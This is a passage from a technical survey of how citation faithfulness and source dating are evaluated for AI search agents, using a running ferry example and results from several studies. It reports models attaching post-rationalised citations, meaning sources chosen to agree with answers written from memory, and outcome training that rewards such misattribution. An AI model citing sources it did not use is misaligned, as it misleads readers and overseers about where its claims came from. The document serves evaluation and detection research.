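The agent's recall falls when it leaves claims without adequate support, and its precision falls when it adds citations that do not help. Counting partial support towards precision avoids penalizing the agent for citing sources that support a claim only in combination, such as the two fare pages in the comparison of ferry and plane.

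Adding citations can raise one measure and lower the other. Suppose an agent makes four claims about the ferry: the fare, the last boat's departure time, the charge for bicycles and the year the service began. At first it cites the fares page for the fare and the timetable for the last boat, and both support their claims. It then adds the luggage page and the operator's home page for the bicycle charge, and a travel blog for the year. Of these three added sources, only the luggage page supports its claim.

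| Version | Claims fully supported | Citations that support | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two citations | 2 of 4 | 2 of 2 | 50% | 100% |
| Five citations | 3 of 4 | 3 of 5 | 75% | 60% |

The second version supports more of its claims, but a reader who checks its five citations will waste time on two. Reporting only recall would encourage an agent to attach every page it found, and reporting only precision would encourage it to cite very little.

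The method of averaging can also change the result. ScholarQA-CS2 calculates precision for each claim and then averages over the claims. For the second version above, the four claims score 1, 1, ½ and 0, which gives 62.5%, while pooling all the citations gives 60%. The gap can be much larger when one claim has many citations, because pooling gives that claim most of the weight.

TREC adapts both measures to its three labels by giving 1 point for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. Suppose an answer has three sentences, one with a fully supporting citation, one with a partially supporting citation and one with no citation. Weighted precision is 1.5 points divided by two citations, or 0.75, and weighted recall is 1.5 points divided by three sentences, or 0.5. Because TREC judged only one citation per sentence, the two measures are equal whenever every sentence has a citation.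 They can therefore reveal missing citations but not unnecessary ones.

### Working links, relevant pages and supported facts

Onweller and colleagues tested how much a citation's appearance reveals about its accuracy. They gave 14 models search tools and a set of research questions, and scored every citation on three yes/no checks:

1. Link works: the address returns readable content.
2. Relevant content: an LLM judge finds that the page is on the same topic as the claim.
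3. Fact check: an LLM judge finds that the page supports the specific facts, figures and dates.

The table gives results for seven of the models. The second column is the share of questions for which the model produced a report with valid citations.

| Model | Cited reports | Link works | Relevant content | Fact check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 90.0% | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.3% | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
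| GPT-5.2 | 100.0% | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.0% | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 100.0% | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| OSS-120B | 40.0% | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

GPT-5.4 is the clearest example of the gap between linking to a relevant page and supporting the claim. All its links worked and about 94% led to a relevant page, but the judge found support for fewer than half of its claims. Across the 11 closed models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were relevant, while the fact-check rate ranged from 39% to 77%. Someone who only clicks on a few links would probably trust these reports too much.

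The exact fact-check rates are less certain than the gap. Onweller and colleagues calibrated their judge by reviewing 50 to 100 of its judgments by hand, but they report no agreement rate. The judges that Leung and colleagues tested with a similar yes/no rubric often rejected good citations, so the true rates may be higher. The rule that extends a citation to earlier sentences may also have lowered the measured rates. For the relevance check, the judge was given only the first 5,000 characters of a page. If the same limit applied to the fact check, any evidence further down the page was left out.

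It is also unclear how many questions each model answered. Onweller and colleagues describe 130, but rates such as 83.3% and 16.7% are possible with 30 questions and not with 130, so each model may have answered only a sample. Newer models have since succeeded the closed models in the table.

Onweller and colleagues then raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150. GPT-5.4's fact-check rate fell from 78.6% to 16.7%, and Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 80.0% to 57.9%, an average drop of 42 percentage points. Scores for links and relevance stayed above 92% throughout. The researchers think the models struggle to combine facts correctly from so much material. Longer searches may also lead to more detailed claims, which are harder to support. The study does not separate the two explanations.

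### DeepTRACE's two matrices

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues test every statement against every source the system lists. Like Zhan and colleagues' check for misattributed claims, this can show that the agent cited the wrong page when a better one was available. The test uses two tables with a row for each statement and a column for each source. The citation matrix marks which sources each statement cites, and the factual-support matrix marks which sources support it. This invented example combines the two:

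| Statement | Fares page | Timetable | Travel blog |
|---|---|---|---|
| An adult ticket costs €12. | Cited, supports | – | Supports |
| The last boat leaves at 18:00. | – | Cited, supports | – |
| Ordinary bicycles cost €5. | Cited | – | Supports |

The main scores come from counting cells:

- Citation accuracy = cells marked in both matrices / cells marked in the citation matrix. Here it is 2/3, or 67%.
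- Citation thoroughness = cells marked in both matrices / cells marked in the factual-support matrix. Here it is 2/4, or 50%.
- Unsupported statements = relevant statements that no listed source supports / all relevant statements. Here it is 0/3.

Every statement in the example has a supporting source, but the bicycle claim cites the wrong one. Citation accuracy is almost the same as precision. Thoroughness is more debatable, because it penalises the first statement for not citing the blog when the fares page is enough. Because the judge considers one source at a time, it marks a statement that needs two sources together as unsupported.

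Narayanan Venkit and colleagues asked nine public systems 303 questions, with results as of 27 August 2025. The table shows five research modes and GPT-5's ordinary web search.

| System | Unsupported statements | Citation accuracy | Citation thoroughness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 12.5% | 79.1% | 87.5% |
| YouChat deep research | 74.6% | 72.3% | 83.5% |
| Gemini deep research | 53.6% | 50.3% | 27.1% |
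| Copilot Think Deeper | 90.2% | 62.1% | 13.2% |
| Perplexity deep research | 97.5% | 58.0% | 9.1% |
| GPT-5 web search | 58.9% | 31.4% | 17.9% |

Citation accuracy isn't enough on its own, because it doesn't measure statements that have no citation. Most of YouChat's citations were accurate, but no listed source supported about three-quarters of its relevant statements.

Some of the figures in *DeepTRACE* are doubtful. Perplexity averaged 30 statements per answer and 0.2 citations per statement, or about six citations per answer, of which three or four should be accurate. But if 97.5% of its seven or so relevant statements per answer had no support, only about one answer in six would contain a relevant statement with any support. Both results can be right only if nearly all the accurate citations belonged to statements the judge had marked irrelevant. The paper also gives Gemini's citation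 accuracy as 50.3% in its table but 40.3% in its text. The abstract's range of 40% to 80% seems to rely on the lower figure.

The judge, GPT-5, made about 80,000 support decisions. On the 100 that two people also checked, its labels correlated with theirs at 0.62, which Narayanan Venkit and colleagues call moderate. The large gaps between systems are probably real despite that much error, but small ones may not be.

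### Judges built for a single task

*Mind2Web 2* uses a separate judge agent for each task, rather than one general prompt for every claim. Each judge agent is a program that follows a marking scheme written for its task. This is possible because the task's author knows what a good answer must contain, even when the answer changes from day to day.

The marking scheme is a tree. Each leaf is a yes/no check, such as whether a cited shop page confirms the price of a wardrobe. An LLM first extracts the item, price and address from the answer, and then checks the claim against the page's text and screenshot. The average tree has 50 nodes and the largest has 603. The checks combine upwards in two ways:

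- If a critical check fails, everything that depends on it scores 0.
- If all the critical checks pass, the score is the average of the other checks.

For example, a task may ask for five pieces of furniture within a budget. The budget is critical, so an agent that exceeds it scores 0. Otherwise, each suitable item earns a fifth of the marks. In 2025 the best system, OpenAI Deep Research, earned an average of 54% of the marks and met every requirement on 28% of the tasks. These scores cover both whether the answer is correct and whether the sources support it.

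The scheme also separates retrieval errors, in which the agent cites an irrelevant page, from synthesis errors, in which it cites the right page but misreports its content, such as the price of a product. Better searching would not fix a synthesis error.

A person checked 720 of the judge agents' yes/no decisions, drawn from 15 tasks, and disagreed with 35. One of the agents' developers then reviewed those 35 with the person, and they concluded that the person had been wrong in 27. Of the remaining eight, three were mistakes by the judge agents, four came from the collapsed page sections, and one came from two sources that gave different years. Without the last case, the judge agents were right 99% of the time.

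This is far better than the agreement in the TREC study, plausibly because the checks are narrow and specific. But the review covered only the disagreements, so it would have missed any error that the person and the judge both made. The method also takes a lot of work. Writing the tasks and their judge agents took more than 1,000 hours, and a new question from a user has no marking scheme yet. An LLM drafts the schemes, but people still have to check and refine them.

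### What a high support score leaves out

Five pages that support a claim may be unreliable, or they may all repeat one press release and so amount to a single source. An entailment check also passes a claim that the agent wrote from memory if the cited page agrees with it. It passes an outdated claim if the page is equally outdated, so some judges search the web for newer facts.

A support score also doesn't measure whether the agent left out evidence. GPT-5 deep research had the best support figures of the systems in the *DeepTRACE* table, with 12.5% of its relevant statements unsupported. But on 55% of the debate questions, such as whether alternative energy can replace fossil fuels, it gave arguments for only one side.

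## Testing whether the agent used the source it cites

A support check can't distinguish a faithful citation from a post-rationalised one. In the ferry example, the agent wrote from memory that the service began in 1962 and cited the history page. The citation still passes the check because the page supports the date.

When an agent answers from memory and then finds a page to cite, a better judge of whether the page supports the claim wouldn't detect it, because the agent chose the page for agreeing with the claim. An agent that does this carefully will have high citation precision.

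In some systems, the model writes the whole answer before a separate search finds pages to attach to it, so the citations can't show where the answer came from. Wallat and colleagues call such citations unfaithful by design. A model that reads the pages first and cites them as it writes is more likely to cite faithfully, but isn't guaranteed to.

Some evidence from inside a model suggests that citing and answering can be separate processes. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, single-fact questions with either a relevant or an irrelevant document. They then copied parts of the model's internal state from one run into the other to find which parts controlled whether it added a citation. When the document was "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", the citation depended a good deal on whether the model had registered that "Uganda" appeared in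 both the document and the question. Changing its internal state at that one word of the question could restore or remove the citation. Its state at the answer mattered less than they had expected it to if the model cited the document because the answer came from it. They studied one model and very uniform questions, so other models may work differently.

To test use from the outside, a grader can change what the model reads and observe what happens. This is a perturbation test. Wallat and colleagues list two things that should hold if a citation is faithful:

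- If the relevant information in the cited page changes, the model should write something different, or turn to other evidence or its memory.
- If someone adds irrelevant material and the answer stays the same, the citation should stay the same too.

Value substitution tests the effect of changed information, and the planting probe tests the effect of irrelevant material.

### The planting probe

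Wallat and colleagues ran the original probe on Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model trained to cite its sources. They took a short phrase that the model had supported with a citation, added it to a different passage and asked the question again. When the model repeated the phrase in its new answer, it cited the altered passage 12% of the time if that passage was random and 57% of the time if it was relevant but previously uncited. They did not measure how often the model cited these passages without the added phrase.

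Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the probe on an open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and added that control. Their version has three steps:

1. The model answers a question from five retrieved passages and ends every sentence with exactly one citation.
2. A program copies four consecutive words from one sentence of the answer to the end of a passage which that sentence did not cite. The passage it did cite stays in place.
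3. The model answers again. The program finds the sentence that best matches the original and records whether it now cites the altered passage.

In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article about him. Khan and Bhuyan then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon that had mentioned neither the actor nor the film. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary.

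The control repeats the last step without the planted words. Subtracting the control's result from the result with the planted words gives the share of citations that the planting caused. Khan and Bhuyan tried three kinds of passage, and the control matters much more for one than for the other two.

| Passage that receives the words | Cited without the planted words | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved, but not cited for this claim | 0% | The planted rate needs no correction. |
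| From an unrelated question | 0.2% | The correction is tiny. |
| Already cited for a different sentence | 100%, if a citation anywhere in the answer counts | The planted rate is meaningless. |

The 0% and the 100% both follow from the design. The result is 0% without the four words because the input is then identical to the original, and the researchers had set the model to give the same output for the same input. The result is 100% in the other case because the program chose passages that the answer already cited. On Natural Questions, a set of real user questions answered from Wikipedia, the model cited such passages in 58 of 69 cases after planting. The control result was 69 out of 69, so the 58 alone is not evidence of severe post-rationalisation.

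The main result comes from passages that the model had retrieved but not cited. On Natural Questions, 52 of 371 citations moved to the altered passage (14.0%, 95% confidence interval 10.4% to 17.8%). The rate was 14.8% on another set based on Wikipedia, 9.1% on a third, and 2.9% on a set based on other web pages. The original study found 57% for this kind of passage. The missing control probably doesn't explain that higher rate, since the control rate here is zero. The two studies also used different models, chose the planted words differently and counted different cases.

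The probe tests the citation, not where the answer came from. The model may well have taken Ledger's name from the article about him and then cited the cartoon. The prompt also told the model to answer from the passages, and the cartoon passage contained words from the claim after the planting, so citing it could count as following instructions, as Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge. They have not checked a sample by hand to see how often this explanation fits. It seems generous in the Ledger case, where a complete and better source was still available.

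### Training on correct answers

Khan and Bhuyan also tested whether training with an outcome reward improves citations. They compared the Qwen model with Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, three open agents that other researchers had trained from it. R-Search was also rewarded for steps in its search, but none of the three was rewarded or penalized for its citations. The table gives the share of citations that moved to the altered passage.

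| Question set | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| HAGRID (Wikipedia) | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| QAMPARI (Wikipedia) | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| RAGTruth (web pages) | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

No agent cited sources more faithfully than the base model by a statistically significant margin. The only significant difference was on RAGTruth, where R-Search was 3.0 percentage points worse. R-Search was also worse on the other three datasets, but those differences could be due to chance.

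The study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about seven percentage points, which is half of the base model's post-rationalisation rate on Natural Questions. The results make a large improvement from training unlikely, but the study could have missed a reduction of a third.

The test conditions were also unfamiliar to the agents, which had learned to run their own searches but were given five fixed passages and a strict citation format. Search-R1 declined to answer 52% of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37% for the base model, so the rates come from somewhat different sets of questions. The study also didn't include a version trained on the same data by another method, so it can't isolate the effect of the reward. Still, the result is unsurprising, because an agent that attaches the wrong source to a correct answer gets full credit. Khan and Bhuyan suggest using the probe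 as a training penalty.

### Value substitution

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, test where the answer came from by changing a fact in everything the model reads:

1. A program finds a number, often a year, that appears in both the answer and the retrieved passages. It skips any number that also appears in the question.
2. It replaces that number with a false one throughout the passages, including their titles.
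3. The model answers the question again. If it gives the false number, it used the passages. If it gives the original number, it used its memory.

For example, the researchers changed the date in passages about the first iPhone to 1967, and a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters wrote that Apple released it on June 29, 1967, which is wrong but faithful to the passages. When they changed a date in the passages about *Smokey and the Bandit* to 1952, the same model still dated the film to 1977 and cited three of the passages.

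Abbas and colleagues tested each of six open models on about 800 factual questions. The table shows the share of answers that came from memory, among those the test could classify.

| Model | Parameters | From memory |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 billion | 1.2% |
| Qwen2.5 | 1.5 billion | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5 | 3 billion | 8.3% |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 8.2% |
| Qwen2.5 | 14 billion | 13.3% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 15.7% |

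Larger Qwen models relied on memory more often, perhaps because they have memorized more. The differences among the three largest could be due to chance. The Llama model relied on memory more often than a Qwen model nearly twice its size, so size is not the only factor.

These rates depend on how far the substituted year is from the true one. The table uses shifts of 18 to 40 years. With shifts of only two to five years, the rate fell to 4.6% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and 8.5% for the 14-billion one. It rose to 16.3% and 17.6% when the shift was 120 to 200 years. It is reasonable for a model to reject a date that puts the Seljuk Empire in the nineteenth century, so the smallest shifts give the fairest estimate of how often a model ignores an ordinary page.

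Leaving the original number anywhere in the input can also distort the result. In an early version of the test, the program changed the text of each passage but not its title. A passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" might then have 2029 in its text, and a model that read 2016 from the title would seem to be using its memory. Correcting this lowered the rate from 18.7% to 8.2% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 22.3% to 15.7% for Llama. Real web pages have more places where the original number can remain, such as captions, addresses and search snippets.

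#### When the model notices the change

In 25.7% of its records, the largest Qwen model gave the false number but included an objection to it. For example, it wrote that the last season of *Jersey Shore* aired in 2029, but added that the dates seemed unusually high and might be an error. The other five models almost never did this. Even with the smallest changes, 7.9% of the largest model's records included an objection.

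Abbas and colleagues count these answers as coming from the passages, because the model reported the false number. Leaving them out would raise the largest model's rate from 13.3% to 20.0%. When three people independently classified 120 of that model's answers, their majority verdict agreed with the program's on 83% of them. In most of the disagreements, the model had followed the passage while objecting to it, and the people had attributed the answer to memory.

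If a model recognises an edited page as faulty, its response shows how it treats suspicious sources, which may differ from how it treats ordinary ones. This could become a bigger problem with stronger models.

### Detecting use without changing the pages

Value substitution requires a new answer for every claim it tests, so a check that takes less work would be useful. Missing citations don't help identify answers from memory. In the four models with at least 3 billion parameters, 89% to 100% of those answers included a citation, about the same as for answers from the passages.

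Abbas and colleagues compared ten checks, using value substitution to determine which answers came from memory. They measured each check with AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen answer from memory as more suspicious than a randomly chosen answer from the passages. A perfect check scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5.

| What the check measures | Number of checks | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
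| How much the passages change the model's prediction of the disputed number | 2 | 0.79 |
| How much they change its prediction of the whole sentence | 2 | 0.67–0.70 |
| How much individual passages contribute to the sentence | 4 | 0.59–0.67 |
| Whether a passage supports the claim, or which answer the model prefers | 2 | 0.46–0.51 |

The entailment check, which tests whether the cited source supports the answer, scored 0.51, no better than guessing. In a separate test on one model, it scored 0.53 when it read only the cited passage. Abbas and colleagues attribute this to a model answering from memory and picking a citation that agrees with what it wrote.

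That explanation doesn't fit this experiment. The researchers had removed the original number from the passages, so they no longer agreed with the answers from memory. In the test on cited passages, none of the 35 answers from memory had its number in the passage it cited, so a good support check should have rejected them all. The entailment models apparently failed to detect the mismatch. Their poor scores are evidence that they handle numbers badly, and a stronger judge might do much better on the edited pages. But it still couldn't detect post-rationalisation in normal use, where the remembered answer and the page usually agree.

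The two best checks compare the model's predictions with and without the passages. If the model gives the number a high probability without the passages, the number is more likely to have come from memory. But a model that can produce a number from memory can still take it from the passages. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model could produce the number without passages for 220 of the claims, yet it followed the edited passages in 191 of those. The checks also need the model's internal probabilities, which developers of closed models generally do not release. They work less well when the grader doesn't know which number to examine. On one model, AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.67 when the check had to consider every number in the answer.

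### Why most warnings would be wrong

Even a fairly accurate check will produce mostly false alarms if post-rationalised citations are uncommon. Suppose that 8% of an agent's citations are post-rationalised, and that a check flags 80% of those and 25% of the rest. For 1,000 citations, the results would be:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-rationalised | 64 | 16 | 80 |
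| Faithful | 230 | 690 | 920 |
| Total | 294 | 706 | 1,000 |

Only 64 of the 294 flagged citations (about 22%) are post-rationalised. For half of the flags to be right, the check would have to flag 7% of faithful citations instead of 25%.

Abbas and colleagues ran into this problem with their own check. At best, 45% of its flags were right. Whether that is good enough depends on the cost of each error:

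- Flagging is worthwhile if the share of correct flags > 1 / (1 + c).

Here, c is the harm from missing a post-rationalised citation divided by the harm from a false alarm. If the two errors are equally harmful, more than half of the flags must be right for the check to be worth using. If 22% are right, a missed case must be at least 3.6 times as harmful as a false alarm. That might be true of a legal brief, where a false alarm only means that someone rereads a sound source.

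An imperfect check could still help estimate how often an agent post-rationalises. The correction for a judge's error rates also works here: (29.4% − 25%) / (80% − 25%) = 8%. But when Abbas and colleagues estimated the overall rate from their check's scores, they were still off by about four percentage points with 150 labelled examples, which is half the rate in this illustration. Running value substitution on a sample of answers is more reliable.

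### Applying the tests to a search agent

The planting probe and value substitution have so far been used only in laboratory tests of single answers. All the models received fixed passages instead of searching the web, and all except Command R+ had at most 14 billion parameters. Value substitution also requires a number that appears in both the answer and the passages. About 70% of answers in the main question set had such a number, compared with 16.5% in a set requiring long explanations.

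If a tester changes the ferry's history page to say that the service began in 1958, a search agent might search again, find 1962 on another site and use that instead, which would be sensible research. To rule this out, the tester has to edit every result that the tools return, which is much easier with a frozen corpus than on the live web.

The tester also needs several runs with the edit and several without, because an agent's answers can vary even when the page doesn't change. *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (2026) cites a study in which the accuracy of five models varied by up to 15% between runs, although the researchers had set the models to give consistent output. If the agent writes 1962 in nearly every run, with or without the edit, it is probably using its memory. If it switches to 1958 in most of the edited runs, it is using the page. These results show how the agent tends to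 behave, but they can't establish what it did in an earlier run.

Studies of larger agents that do search offer indirect and conflicting evidence. *LiveBrowseComp* examined what four agents did after retrieving a document that supported the correct answer. The evidence appeared in their reasoning or final answer within the next three rounds only 25% to 32% of the time. This suggests that agents ignore much of what they find, though some of the evidence may have been redundant.

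*Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) suggests that answering purely from memory is rare on hard questions. On 366 questions, agents that retrieved the key evidence were right 73.8% of the time, while those that didn't were right only 2.2% of the time. But an agent that remembers an answer can search for it by name and retrieve the page that confirms it. The study reports that it can't distinguish such cases from skilful searching.

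### Whether use matters if the claim is supported

Someone who only wants to know when the ferry service began has little reason to care how the agent produced the date, because the history page confirms it. In *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) call this corroborative attribution: the source shows whether the output is correct. Contributive attribution identifies what the output came from, which in their account is mainly the model's training data. A source can corroborate a claim even if the model never used that source.

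A reliable page that gives 1962 is good evidence for 1962 even if the agent did not get the date from it, so Abbas and colleagues go too far when they argue that a page which did not produce a claim cannot confirm it. The more serious concern is that an agent looking for agreement may pass over three pages that give 1964, and the reader will never learn about them.

Relying on readers to check citations is also optimistic. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), Ouyang and Narechania asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems. On every system, the students opened or hovered over fewer than a quarter of the references. A much larger experiment, *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), found no evidence that people noticed invalid references, even when they spent more time on the answer. Checking seems to help when citations are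 irrelevant. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), people who checked random citations trusted the answers no more than answers without citations. But a post-rationalised citation would pass this check, because the page does support the claim.

The origin of a claim matters more when someone has to correct the system or take responsibility for its output. Worledge and colleagues give the example of a lawyer who needs to know both that a legal document follows local law and which earlier documents its wording came from. Likewise, if an agent keeps giving an outdated fare, its developer needs to know whether to fix the search tool or stop the model from relying on memory.

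Whether an agent used the source it cites also matters to anyone choosing an agent, because one that relies on memory may do badly on questions about recent events. *LiveBrowseComp* tests agents on 335 new questions that depend on little-known facts from the previous 90 days. Without tools, every agent answered fewer than 2% of them correctly. With search, the agents scored about 25 to 40 points lower than on the older BrowseComp questions, although people needed a similar amount of effort for both sets.

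## Establishing the dates of a source

A grader needs a source's date to decide whether the source is current. A web page has several dates, which can be years apart, and some may be missing or wrong.

### Four dates

Suppose the ferry operator put its winter timetable online on 20 August and corrected a phone number on it on 28 September. On 1 October, the agent's page reader returned a copy it had downloaded on 30 September.

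| Date | What it records | Winter timetable |
|---|---|---|
| Fact date | When the fact held | The last boat leaves at 18:00 from 15 September |
| Publication date | When the page first appeared | 20 August |
| Modification date | When the page last changed | 28 September |
| Retrieval time | When the service downloaded the copy the agent read | 30 September |

The fact date determines whether a claim is right for the time the question asks about, and the other three dates are only clues to it. The operator's newest page on 1 September was the winter timetable, but it gave the wrong time for the last boat that day.

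A page's modification date can be recent even when the copy a model reads was retrieved much earlier. For example, NIST runs a public beacon that includes a number that rises every minute, so the live page was at most about a minute old by its modification date. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* reports that Anthropic's page-fetching tool, when asked for the current number, usually returned a copy it had retrieved on 24 October, more than ten days earlier.

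Even the publication date can mean several things. *When is an article actually published?* (2015) found that publishers of scientific journals give the dates when an article was received, revised, accepted, put online and published in print. To check whether an agent could have read the article, a grader should use the online date.

### How programs find a page's date

A program can look for a date in several parts of a page:

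| Where the date is | What the program reads | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Structured data | A block of machine-readable data, often in a format called JSON-LD, with fields such as "datePublished" and "dateModified" | Visitors never see it, so an error can go unnoticed |
| Meta tags | Labels in the page's code that describe the page | Same problem |
| Time tags | Code that marks a piece of text as a date or time | The date may belong to a comment or another article |
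| Visible text | "Updated 3 August" | The date may refer to an event, or leave out the year |
| Web address | An address containing "/2017/12/09/" | It usually stays the same when the page changes |

*ReGKG-2025* (Klimin, 2026) shows how often each part supplies the date on news sites. Klimin collected 281,620 archived news pages to fill a gap in a news database and recorded how his program dated each one.

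| Source of the date | Share of pages |
|---|---|
| JSON-LD | 62.2% |
| Meta tags and other HTML metadata | 20.2% |
| Time tags | 3.5% |
| Fallback guess by the extraction software | 14.1% |

All the fallback dates and a few of the others, 15.7% of dates in total, gave a day without a time. Klimin's program stored most of these as midnight, which created a false peak in publications at that hour. A grader should therefore record how precise a date is. Otherwise, a page published at 15:00 could appear to have been available to an agent that ran at 09:00 on the same day.

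These shares cover only the pages that the program could date, because Klimin discarded the rest. *Navigating the Shift* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a better idea of how many pages have no usable date. The study compared the age of the pages cited by three AI answer engines with the age of Google's top results, using 100 questions about consumer electronics and 100 about cars. Its program looked for dates in meta tags, structured data, time tags and visible text, and chose a publication date over a modification date when it found both.

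| Engine | Electronics: pages dated | Electronics: median age | Cars: pages dated | Cars: median age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 92.5% | 62 days | 60.9% | 148 days |
| GPT-4o | 93.0% | 80 days | 73.4% | 162 days |
| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 63.0% | 90 days | 42.6% | 217 days |
| Google Search | 61.5% | 130 days | 44.3% | 493 days |

The answer engines appear to cite newer pages than Google, but the median age covers only the dated pages. For cars, more than half of the pages from Google and Perplexity had no date, so the true median could be much higher or lower. The undated pages may well differ from the dated ones. A manufacturer's product page, for example, often has no date even if someone updates it every week.

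#### Which date to choose

Preferring the publication date works well for news articles, which usually change little after they appear, but badly for pages that their owners keep revising. Suppose the ferry's luggage page first appeared on 4 March 2024, the operator last changed it on 28 September 2026, and a notice in its sidebar is dated 30 September 2026. On 1 October 2026, the rule that Chen and colleagues used would treat the page as 941 days old.

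Other programs use different rules. *Focused Crawl of Web Archives to Build Event Collections* (2018) chooses the earliest date it finds, which would also give 941 days. *Harvest* (2021), a tool for extracting posts from web forums, tends to choose the latest. On the luggage page, that rule would pick the sidebar notice's date and make the page one day old.

Each dating rule suits the kind of page it was designed for. The earliest date on a news page is probably the original publication date, but the dates near a forum post may include older ones, such as when its author joined. A grader who handles many kinds of page should record the publication and modification dates separately. Neither date is enough to show when the operator last checked the bicycle charge.

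### How often the dates are wrong

Measuring the error rate requires pages whose real dates are known. *Carbon Dating The Web* (2013) describes collecting them from sources with reliable timestamps, such as news feeds. Neither Klimin nor Chen and colleagues tested their extracted dates this way, so their studies show how often a program finds a date but not how often the date is right.

Klimin checked publication times against archive capture times. An archive can't save a page before it exists, so a capture time earlier than the publication time means something is wrong. This happened for 8,062 pages, or 2.9%. The program may have extracted the wrong date, or the publisher may have changed the page between the capture and the stated publication time.

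The check catches a false date only if it is too late and the archive saved the page before that date, so the 2.9% is not an error rate. If a program dates a June article to May, the article passes. Klimin recommends an independent audit before anyone treats the times as verified.

A grader can use similar reasoning to narrow down the date of a single page. If a search engine or archive saved the page on 10 June, the page appeared no later than that. *When is an article actually published?* used tweets for the same purpose, since nobody can link to an article before it is online. The content can also set an earliest date for the current version, because a page that reports an election result must have been written or edited after the votes were counted. These limits may be far apart, since archives often save pages long after they appear, but they can still rule out a false date.

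### New dates on old text

A publisher can make a page look current by changing only its date. *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?* (Fang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research that found most page updates are minor edits, such as typo corrections, which still reset the displayed date. Publishers have a reason to make pages look current because search engines often rank recent pages higher.

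Fang and colleagues tested whether language models also favour newer dates. They asked seven models, including GPT-4o and versions of Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, to rank 100 passages by how well they answered a question. The researchers then added an invented publication date to the start of each passage. The lowest-ranked passage received 2025, and each passage above it received a date one year earlier, down to 1926 for the highest-ranked. The models then ranked the passages again.

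The largest move by a single passage was 95 places. The average date of the top ten passages became 0.8 to 4.8 years later, depending on the model and question set. That is modest, since moving the ten newest passages to the top would have made it 90 years later. Some of the change may be random. The top ten started with the oldest dates, so any passage that entered from below made the average later, whatever the reason it moved up. Repeating the ranking without dates would show how much of the change would occur without them.

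A second test avoids much of this problem. Four open models chose between two passages that people had judged equally relevant. The researchers then labeled the chosen passage with the date 1980 and the other with 2025, and asked again with the passages in the same order. The models switched their choice in up to 25% of cases on average. These models are old, and newer ones may respond differently, but an agent with the same bias would tend to open and cite pages whose owners had only updated the date.

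A recent modification date shows that something on the page changed, but not that anyone revised the sentence behind the claim. If the operator changed the luggage page on 28 September only to correct a phone number, the date doesn't show whether the €5 bicycle charge is current. A grader can compare the passage with an archived copy to see whether the wording changed. The wording may stay the same because someone checked the charge and found it correct, or because nobody looked at it.

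### Old dates on newer text

The opposite error occurs when a page contains information from after its stated date. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) shows a search result dated January 2024 containing news of the Nobel Peace Prize announced in October 2024.

A source's date matters most when a test asks what an agent could have known at a past date. To test forecasting, for example, researchers ask a model about events whose outcomes are already known, and limit its search to pages from before the question opened. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) checked whether such limits work. They ran searches for 393 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, using the date filters of Google and DuckDuckGo, and had an LLM judge check the pages for later information.

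The judge found later information in 33.2% of 38,879 pages from Google and 34.5% of 34,454 pages from DuckDuckGo. For 41% of the questions on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo, at least one page gave away the answer. On a sample of 134 pages, the judge agreed with people about how serious the leak was 76% of the time, and most disagreements were between neighbouring levels of seriousness.

El Lahib and colleagues describe several ways in which later information gets in:

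- **Updates.** A database of missile tests first appeared in 2017, and its owner was still adding launches in 2023. Its publication date was correct, but much of its content was newer.
- **Related articles.** A 2016 article about North Korean missiles had a list of related articles beside it, which mentioned a launch in December 2023.
- **False modification dates.** A page that gave 2020 as its last update stated that Finland had joined NATO in 2023.
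- **Omissions.** A timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran ran to 2025 and included no war, so a model could infer that none had happened.

A third of the pages contained later information, but not all of those pages had false dates. The missile database was correctly dated, and the 2016 article itself had not changed. Older cutoffs also leave more time for updates, so the share of Google pages with later information was about 46% for questions opened in 2021 and 2022, but 27% for those opened in 2025.

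These leaks can make a forecaster look much better than it is. El Lahib and colleagues gave gpt-oss-120b 93 yes/no questions from 2025 for which at least one page revealed the answer. They scored its forecasts by the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so 0 is perfect and always predicting 50% scores 0.25. The model scored 0.242 with pages free of later information and 0.108 with the worst leaks.

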